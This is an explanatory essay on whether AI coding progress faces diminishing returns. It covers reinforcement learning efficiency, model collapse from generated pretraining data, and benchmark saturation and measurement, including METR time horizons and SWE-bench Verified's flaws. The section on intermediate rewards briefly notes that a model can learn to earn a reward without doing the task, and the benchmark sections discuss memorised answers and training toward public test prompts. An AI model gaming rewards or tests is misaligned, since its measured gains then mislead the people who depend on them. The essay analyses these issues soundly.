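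The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to examine in chess, because researchers can estimate the probability that a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. A model will find a move with a probability of 5% about once in 20 tries, but if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, it will find them all only about once in 8,000. Training that makes each move more likely can therefore lead the model to whole solutions that it would almost never have found before.

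The evidence from software engineering leans towards reinforcement learning making agents more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. In *SWE-Master* (2026), it raised a 32B programming agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4% with one attempt. When a ranking system chose the best of eight attempts, the gain shrank to 0.6 points, from 70.2% to 70.8%. The ranking system can overlook a correct attempt, so these scores may be lower than pass@8, the share of problems solved by at least one of eight attempts. However, Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose along with its first-attempt score. Meta measured this on the training problems, so part of the rise may reflect learning those particular problems.

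None of these tests can prove that a base model would never have found a solution, because more attempts might always turn one up. But for a training loop, it matters less whether a solution is new to the model or was only rare. If training on other problems raises the solve rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure rises from under 1% to 34%. The developer can then train on that problem too. A method that only makes existing successes more frequent can therefore keep extending the set of problems a model can learn from, provided it doesn't suppress the rare successes along the way.

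### Less signal from long tasks

Programming agents now work on tasks that take thousands of steps, and longer tasks make reinforcement learning use more compute for each result the model learns from. The philosopher Toby Ord describes this problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model gets something to learn from at every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward it gets only one result at the end of the whole attempt.

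A result of that kind carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward gives 1 bit of information per attempt at a solve rate of 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The maximum is therefore 1 bit whether the attempt is a maths answer of 1,000 tokens or a program that takes a million tokens to write. If developers keep moving to longer tasks, they will get less information from the reward per unit of compute.

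Long tasks are also harder to complete. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. When an attempt fails, the usual training update doesn't identify the faulty step. Microsoft AI, for example, spreads the reward evenly over every token in an attempt, so a failed attempt with one bad step and 499 good ones makes all 500 less likely. These errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but running more attempts takes more compute.

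Ord's calculation puts a limit on how much information the reward can carry, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of information about spelling, names and other details that do little for its programming. A single bit showing whether a repair worked may be far more useful. Skills can also carry over from short tasks, where each reward takes little compute to obtain. Microsoft AI found that including maths, science and contest problems made its agent's training more stable and improved its software engineering.

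Another response is to reward progress before an attempt ends. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a way to do this for programming agents by scoring intermediate steps against a rubric. He et al. found that giving agents at least three checkable signals during each attempt helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. But extra attempts had the lowest returns in their experiments. With the exponent for software engineering, that increase in attempts would remove only about 3% to 7% of the removable loss. The intermediate rewards made training more efficient but did not change the returns to new tasks or environments.

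Developers can also avoid starting every attempt from the beginning. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the project's files and the agent's working context after each turn, then launches several new attempts from a saved point. Suppose a task has two halves, each with a 10% chance of success. An agent that starts over each time needs about 100 full attempts for one success. If the developer can tell when the first half has succeeded, about ten tries at each half are enough, which uses as much compute as ten full attempts.

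In training a 27B Qwen model, this kind of branching beat a standard method by 13.9 points across three benchmarks of long programming tasks and cut the time per training step by 39.5%. He and colleagues found a much smaller effect from intermediate rewards, though with different tasks and models. The branching result suggests that a good part of the inefficiency on long tasks comes from how developers collect attempts, which they can change.

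Both remedies make checking harder. Rewarding intermediate steps gives a model another reward it can learn to earn without doing the task, and judging whether a large, half-finished program is on the right track can be as hard as judging the finished one. Branching avoids part of this problem if a test of the final program still decides the reward.

### A gain that can happen only once

As the first section explained, progress can slow just because compute for reinforcement learning stops growing faster than total training compute. On this basis, several forecasters argued in 2025 and early 2026 that AI progress had recently sped up because reinforcement learning's share of training compute had grown rapidly from a low level. They expected the speedup to end once that share could grow no further.

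The table shows an example in which total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning compute grows sixteenfold a year until it reaches 64% of the total. The last column uses the equal-steps curve, with a gain of 10 points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning compute | Share | Points gained that year |
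|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 12 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 256 | 16% | 12 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 64% | 12 |
| 4 | 25,600 | 16,384 | 64% | 6 |

The yearly gain halves in year 4. The model keeps the 18 extra points it gained while the share was growing, but it can't gain them again.

Reinforcement learning compute grew rapidly at first. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone.

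But developers did not all reach the limit at the same time. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without human examples of reasoning, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Qwen used around 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer at 5% could increase its reinforcement learning compute twentyfold before it matched its pretraining compute. On the equal-steps curve, that would add another 13 points.

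The chess experiments also suggest that, contrary to the argument, reinforcement learning and pretraining aren't separate sources of progress. Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss (better predictions of unseen games) reached higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1B language model trained on maths showed the same pattern. A better base model can therefore raise the returns to reinforcement learning even after reinforcement learning's share of compute has stopped growing. The best share also rose with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for the smallest chess model in the comparison, so the one-time gain from raising the share doesn't end at a fixed point.

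The forecasts used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. In one forecast from 2025, reinforcement learning would move the older trend forward by less than a year, and then the old pace would return. Another forecast, from early 2026, was for a slowdown during 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings by the end of that year or in 2027. Kourabi and Patel instead predicted that OpenAI would progress even faster, because they thought it had fixed its problems with pretraining and could now improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

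Some of the early data fitted the one-time-gain argument. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon seemed to some observers to have returned to its older slope after o3, though at 50% it kept rising quickly. By December 2026, however, the predicted general slowdown had not appeared. This is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against the arithmetic behind them, which is that reinforcement learning compute can't grow faster than total compute forever. The forecasts also depended on base models and training methods improving no faster than before.

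## Using generated text in pretraining

Developers can also add generated text to pretraining, hoping to get a better base model for later training. They have a strong reason to try, because compute for pretraining is growing considerably faster than the supply of web text (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*), and good public code is limited too. Repeating the same text helps only for a while. Earlier work found that four passes over a text collection were nearly as good as unlimited fresh text, but that returns fell rapidly after about 40.

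Better data can make pretraining much more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made compute 12.0 times as effective, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. Those datasets improved through wider web collection and better filtering, so the result is weak evidence about generated text.

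### What a better base model changes

A better base model can sometimes solve problems that its predecessor never solved, which gives reinforcement learning correct solutions to reinforce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes experiments that applied reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

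In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers controlled which problems a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited number of moderately hard problems, raising pass@128 on much harder problems by more than 22 points. When pretraining covered the moderately hard problems more fully, reinforcement learning added less, but the final model was still better.

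The base model doesn't set an absolute limit on what later training can achieve. In a controlled experiment reported in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a base model practically never solved the hardest problems, even in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved them within 16. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that later training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but loss figures alone can't show whether generated text contributed.

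### How model collapse happens

The best-known objection to training on generated text is model collapse, in which successive models lose more and more of what the original text contained. It happens in steps:

1. A model learns from human-written text, in which some material is rare.
2. The model writes a new collection of text. By chance, some of the rare material appears too seldom or not at all.
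3. The next model trains only on the new collection, so it learns a narrower range of material.
4. That model writes the next collection, and the losses build up.

Suppose an unusual programming function appears in a share $q$ of programs, and a model that has learned this share perfectly writes $M$ new programs. The chance that none of them contains the function is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}$$

If that happens, the next model has no examples of the function to learn from. The table shows the chance that the function has disappeared, assuming every collection is the same size and replaces the previous one.

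| Appearances in the original | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. Common material can therefore survive for many generations while rare material disappears. This calculation leaves out the errors that real models make because they can't represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

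Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a Meta model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Later generations were worse at predicting the original articles and produced some text that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

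The experiment used a very small model, discarded most or all of the human text, and included no check of the model's output. The model also searched for highly probable continuations, which tends to lose rare material faster than random sampling does.

### Keeping the human text and filtering the rest

Developers can keep old text when they add new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, which the researchers used to train a fresh model. Predictions of the original stories got worse with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers also kept all the earlier stories.

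Models still got worse, though more slowly, when they trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories, so the larger training set wasn't the reason. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whoever wrote it.

The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. Count the error from fitting the original data as 1. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, so the error reaches 100 after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ adds at most $1/i^2$, and the total never exceeds

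$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

An error that stays below a limit can still be larger than it would be with human data alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing meanings of model collapse, describes an opposing view that any lasting share of generated data seriously harms later models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) cites work in which adding generated data improved models less than adding human data would have, which is a form of diminishing returns even if no model gets worse.

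Filtering can improve the returns, but only as far as the filter is accurate. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. When a verifier removed bad images, the generator's digits came to look like those of a generator trained on all 60,000 originals, but without the verifier they deteriorated badly.

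Their mathematical analysis, again for linear regression, shows that repeated filtering pulls a model towards whatever the verifier favours, so a slightly biased verifier can help a weak model but harm a strong one. For example, if the right value is 10 and the verifier's preferences centre on 9, a model that starts at 5 improves until it reaches 9, but one that starts at 9.8 gets worse until it does.

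The best filter also changes as the model improves. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) shows that, with an excellent judge, the filter should favour easy examples when the generator is weak and hard ones when it is strong.

Frontier developers avoid the conditions under which collapse is worst. They can keep their archives of human text, and training sets have usually grown. Meta's went from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Yi and colleagues note that developers rarely use generated data without filtering it. But archives can't help with programming languages and libraries that appeared after generated code became common. If most public examples of a new library come from models, the models' mistakes could crowd out correct but unusual ways of using it.

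### Models that write whatever they like

More recent experiments test whether a capable model can improve by pretraining on its own unguided text. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It started each document from nothing or from a few tokens of real text. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, none of which involved programming.

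| Model and opening text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Every average fell, and the larger model lost slightly more than the smaller one. Filtering the text by how well the model predicted it did not help. In one 13B run, predictions of the original text improved after the first round, but the next two rounds reversed the improvement. In another comparison from the same study, predictions got slightly worse even in the first round.

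Training instead on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's own curated training data raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings alone don't explain the declines. The generated text also got worse. GPT-4o preferred the original text to samples the 7B model generated without a prompt 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

Nakamura and colleagues infer that successful self-improvement elsewhere depends on "external intelligence" from the people who design the process. That is plausible, but they tested only self-improvement without such guidance. Their models were also much smaller than frontier models, though comparing the 7B and 13B models gave no sign that size would help.

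Unguided text can bring small gains when training is gentler. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small base models on about 5 million tokens that the models had written without a prompt. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, peaked at a sixtieth of the one Nakamura and colleagues used for their 7B model.

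Training on generated text improved a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on reasoning tests and, modestly, on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. In school maths, the most varied generated text produced a sharp early gain that then faded. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gained nothing in maths and got substantially worse at programming. Training the Qwen model on a public collection of general text didn't produce the same gains in reasoning, maths and programming, so more training alone doesn't explain them.

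The Qwen model learned most from its own text, less from that of a larger model of the same generation, and least from that of a newer, more capable Qwen model. If the model had been learning new skills from the text, the most capable model's text should have helped most. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that training brought out abilities the model already had. That explanation also fits the finding that adding more generated text brought little further lasting benefit.

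### Getting more from the same text

Better results come from methods that return to the original documents. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. It doesn't directly teach a model how a research paper relates to the code that implements it. Their method uses those relationships without a stronger teacher:

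1. The researchers find pairs of similar documents in the pretraining text.
2. They train the model to write the second document of each pair when it sees the first.
3. The model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the researchers pretrain a model from scratch on the real and generated documents together.

The test used a model with 3 billion parameters. The baseline repeated the real text 20 times, and another comparison model trained on far more real text. All three trained on the same total number of tokens.

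| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Baseline score on questions | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Points gained with generated documents | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Points gained with far more real text | 5.5 | 1.7 |

In the two experiments, generated documents therefore brought 42% and 48% of the gain from extra real text. They did less well on other measures. In the larger experiment, for example, they brought only a sixth of the improvement that extra real text did in predicting one collection of web pages. Comparing equal token counts also leaves out the compute used to train the model that wrote the documents and to generate its text.

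The generated documents improved with scale. Factual errors appeared in 15.1% of documents from the smaller experiment and 8.7% from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. But the researchers ran the method only once at each scale, so they didn't test whether the improved model could write better documents for another round of training.

Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) come closer to testing that in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a small collection of articles and asked it questions about them. Repeated training on the originals raised accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while training on the model's own rephrased versions raised it by 16.6 points. Each doubling of the number of versions added about the same amount, even after hundreds of versions.

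The method did much less for anatomy questions. Rephrasing a textbook raised accuracy by 3.0 points, while letting the model look up passages in the book raised it by 12.6. The book contained useful information that the model did not learn from either the original or the rephrased text.

Kotha and colleagues also varied the model that did the rephrasing. For an 8B student, replacing a 3B rephraser with an 8B one added 3.8 points, but moving to a 70B one added only 1.2 more. Training the rephraser on the articles first didn't help. A second round with the improved model as the rephraser would therefore probably add little. But stronger students gained more from the same rephrased text.

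Kim and colleagues pretrained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch on 200 million tokens of web text and on versions of that text rephrased by Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 rephrased versions of each document, the model predicted unseen web text as well as if it had trained on 1.48 times as much real text. The benefit then seemed to level off.

Based on the reported average document lengths, those versions totaled about 3.7 billion tokens and helped the student as much as about 96 million tokens of fresh web text. The student needed nearly 40 generated tokens to match one new real token. This can still be useful when compute is plentiful and new text is scarce.

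Kim and colleagues raised the limit by joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", which increased the benefit from 1.48 to 1.64 times. Inserting explanations that connected each part of the original document to the next increased it to 1.80 times. These long documents also improved predictions of Python code from GitHub more than separate rephrased documents did. A model five times as large gained more from all three methods. But the model that wrote the text was much stronger than either model trained on it, so some of the gain may be distillation.

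### Where new information comes from

The data-processing inequality, which underlies the limit on sharpening, implies that a model can't add information about the world by rewriting its own knowledge. But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. A program's source code can determine what the program prints for every input, yet a model may not be able to work that out from reading the code. A written explanation of each step the program takes adds no information in principle, but it may still teach the model a lot.

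In the experiments on unguided text, almost all the information came from the model itself. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining drew on relationships between real documents. Rephrasing drew on the articles, the writer model's existing knowledge, and people's instructions for rewriting the articles. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the writer model also had knowledge from a far larger collection of text than the student model was trained on.

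Rewriting existing code, manuals and bug reports can help a model learn more about programming from them. This should help most with languages and libraries that little has been written about, because a model has few chances to learn them in ordinary pretraining. Rewriting can also connect a bug with its fix, or a design document with the finished program. Stronger models may be better at learning from such material, but a fixed collection contains a limited amount of unused information, so each new rewrite of it should add less.

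Running programs, measuring their speed and watching people use them can add information that the training data doesn't contain. Developers can include the results in the next round of pretraining, along with solutions that a model found through reinforcement learning and that passed reliable tests. Suppose a new version of a library reverses the order of a function's two arguments. A model couldn't discover the change by rewriting the old manual, but it might by running an old program with the new library.

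## Measuring progress in a skill that is already strong

A model's score on a programming test can level off while the model keeps getting better at programming. Scores can't exceed 100%, and most tests contain some tasks that even a perfect programmer would fail, so the scores of strong models bunch up near the top. Researchers call this benchmark saturation. It affects the best models most, and the debate over diminishing returns is about those models.

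### Small gains near the top

A rise from 90% to 95% looks smaller than a rise from 50% to 60%. But the model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its failures, while the one that goes from 50% to 60% has removed only a fifth of them. One scale that takes this into account is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, the rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, and the rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41.

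Broken tasks make the improvement look even smaller. If 4% of the tasks have faulty tests that no program can pass, a model whose overall score rises from 90% to 95% has gone from 94% to 99% on the working tasks, a gain of 1.85 in log-odds.

A constant pace in log-odds therefore looks like a slowdown in percentage points. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that the odds of solving a task on SWE-bench Verified, the repair benchmark used in several experiments above, have grown about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, scores would rise from 50% to 85% after one year, 97% after two and 99.5% after three. The yearly gain would fall from 35 points to 12 and then to about 2.

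Even in log-odds, progress is hard to measure on a test that models have nearly solved, because so few failures remain. On a test of 500 tasks, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.09 for a model that solves half of them, 0.2 for one that solves 95%, and 0.45 for one that solves 99% and so has only five failures left. A gain of 0.75 in log-odds may also take a different amount of added skill near the top of the scale than in the middle.

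### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Within two years the company abandoned the new version too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and raises the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

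The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests passed only one particular implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention, so a working solution failed if it had no function by that name. Other tests checked more than the description included. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

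About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole test, are flawed, and the trend depends on how we treat them. The raw scores show a slowdown over the last six months, with the odds of success growing at a rate of twofold a year, compared with 5.8-fold over the longer period. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, and success on the other tasks would have risen from 90% to 97% over those six months. That would be an acceleration, with the odds growing at a rate of about twelvefold a year.

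That second calculation overstates the success rate on sound tasks, because models did solve some of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of when the project introduced it. If 31 of the top-scoring model's successes were on flawed tasks, its success rate on the sound ones would be 89%, not 97%.

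A model can pass an unfair test if the answer leaked into its training data. The tasks come from public projects, and AI developers train on public code. To check what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

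OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now labels it "Flawed". Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks. In February 2026, it made a major upgrade to its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. A better scaffold can raise a score without any change in the model, so scores from before and after the upgrade are hard to compare.

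OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same leak check found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Some newer tests use much longer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) tested agents on command-line tasks that took them an average of 94 minutes. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, solving about 36 of 77 tasks, a count inferred from the reported costs.

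That leaves plenty of room for now. But if the odds of success grew as fast as they did on SWE-bench Verified, the best model would solve about 84% of those tasks after one year and 97% after two.

### Scales with no fixed top

Researchers have built several scales that don't stop at 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

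$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all these quantities together from a large collection of scores. Old and new models may never have taken the same test, but models in between have taken both the old tests and the new ones, which links them.

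A straight line on the ECI means that the log-odds on any benchmark rise by the same amount each year. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A benchmark with many broken tasks levels off below 100%, which can make strong models look closer together than they are. The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions, so a model with an ECI of 150 isn't 50% more capable than one with an ECI of 100.

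METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then tests each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, so the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. The model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads both horizons off the same curve, and that the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent without review.

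People usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. The table shows the same hypothetical progress measured in hours, in doublings, and as a score on a test of four-hour tasks.

| Year | Time horizon | Hours gained | Doublings | Score on four-hour tasks | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – | 20% | – |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 33% | 13 |
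| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 | 1 | 80% | 13 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 16 | 1 | 89% | 9 |

Progress speeds up every year when measured in hours, stays steady when measured in doublings, and slows from year 4 onwards when measured by test score. No one has an independent unit of programming skill, so none of these is the true shape of the curve. Anyone who says progress is "exponential" or "levelling off" therefore has to say which scale they are using.

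Even a doubling on METR's scale may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models keep doubling their horizons at the same rate after passing 30 minutes, their underlying progress has sped up. A slowdown in doublings at that point may only reflect that difficulty rises faster with task length there.

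In July 2026, METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where a result can keep improving, such as making a program faster. On a small budget, an AI agent often achieves more than people would for the same money, but its returns diminish sooner. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR then ran six agents, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but no agent had an expenditure horizon above about $3,000, which is what a 1.2% improvement costs in human labour.

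So few runs can't establish a trend, and any trend would need careful interpretation. A straight line in dollars would mean that the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which agents still match people, grows by the same amount each year. But if an agent's gains rise with the square root of its spending, an agent that achieves twice as much at every budget has a horizon four times as long. Once agents' returns fall no faster than people's, their performance curves may never cross, which would leave the horizon undefined. Steady improvement in agents could therefore look like an explosion in the horizon shortly before it becomes undefined.

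### Why the strongest models have become hard to measure

A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it have a limited range of difficulty. METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and acknowledged at the time that the newest models failed relatively few of them. *How to game the METR plot* had already complained that 14 prompts dominated the discussion of AI progress in 2025. The prompts' topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps unintentionally.

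With so few failures to measure, the estimates became very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Analysis choices also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

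Long tasks are also hard to time. METR often has to estimate how long they would take a person, because few or no people have completed them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would lengthen or shorten the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the available data couldn't rule out.

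METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The team describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure, and it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

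Results on the open-ended tasks were weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

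That is progress, but nobody can say how fast it is. Expert grades have no natural unit, each one takes skilled labour, and experts may disagree about whether a design meets the bar. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This matters for judging diminishing returns because the tests that give the clearest trends measure easily checked work, which training is most likely to keep improving.

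### Test results and work inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure how much models' performance differs between tests and ordinary research work. He estimated METR time horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their ECI scores. He then compared these with figures on how the models perform in each company's own work, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

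For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the same method gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is compatible with OpenAI's reports of agents completing much longer tasks, because the horizon depends on how reliable a model is at short tasks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it reported that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. An agent can finish nearly half of the three-hour tasks and still fail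 more than a fifth of the half-hour ones. A single horizon also doesn't show how much success varied with the type of work, which a manager would want to know. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

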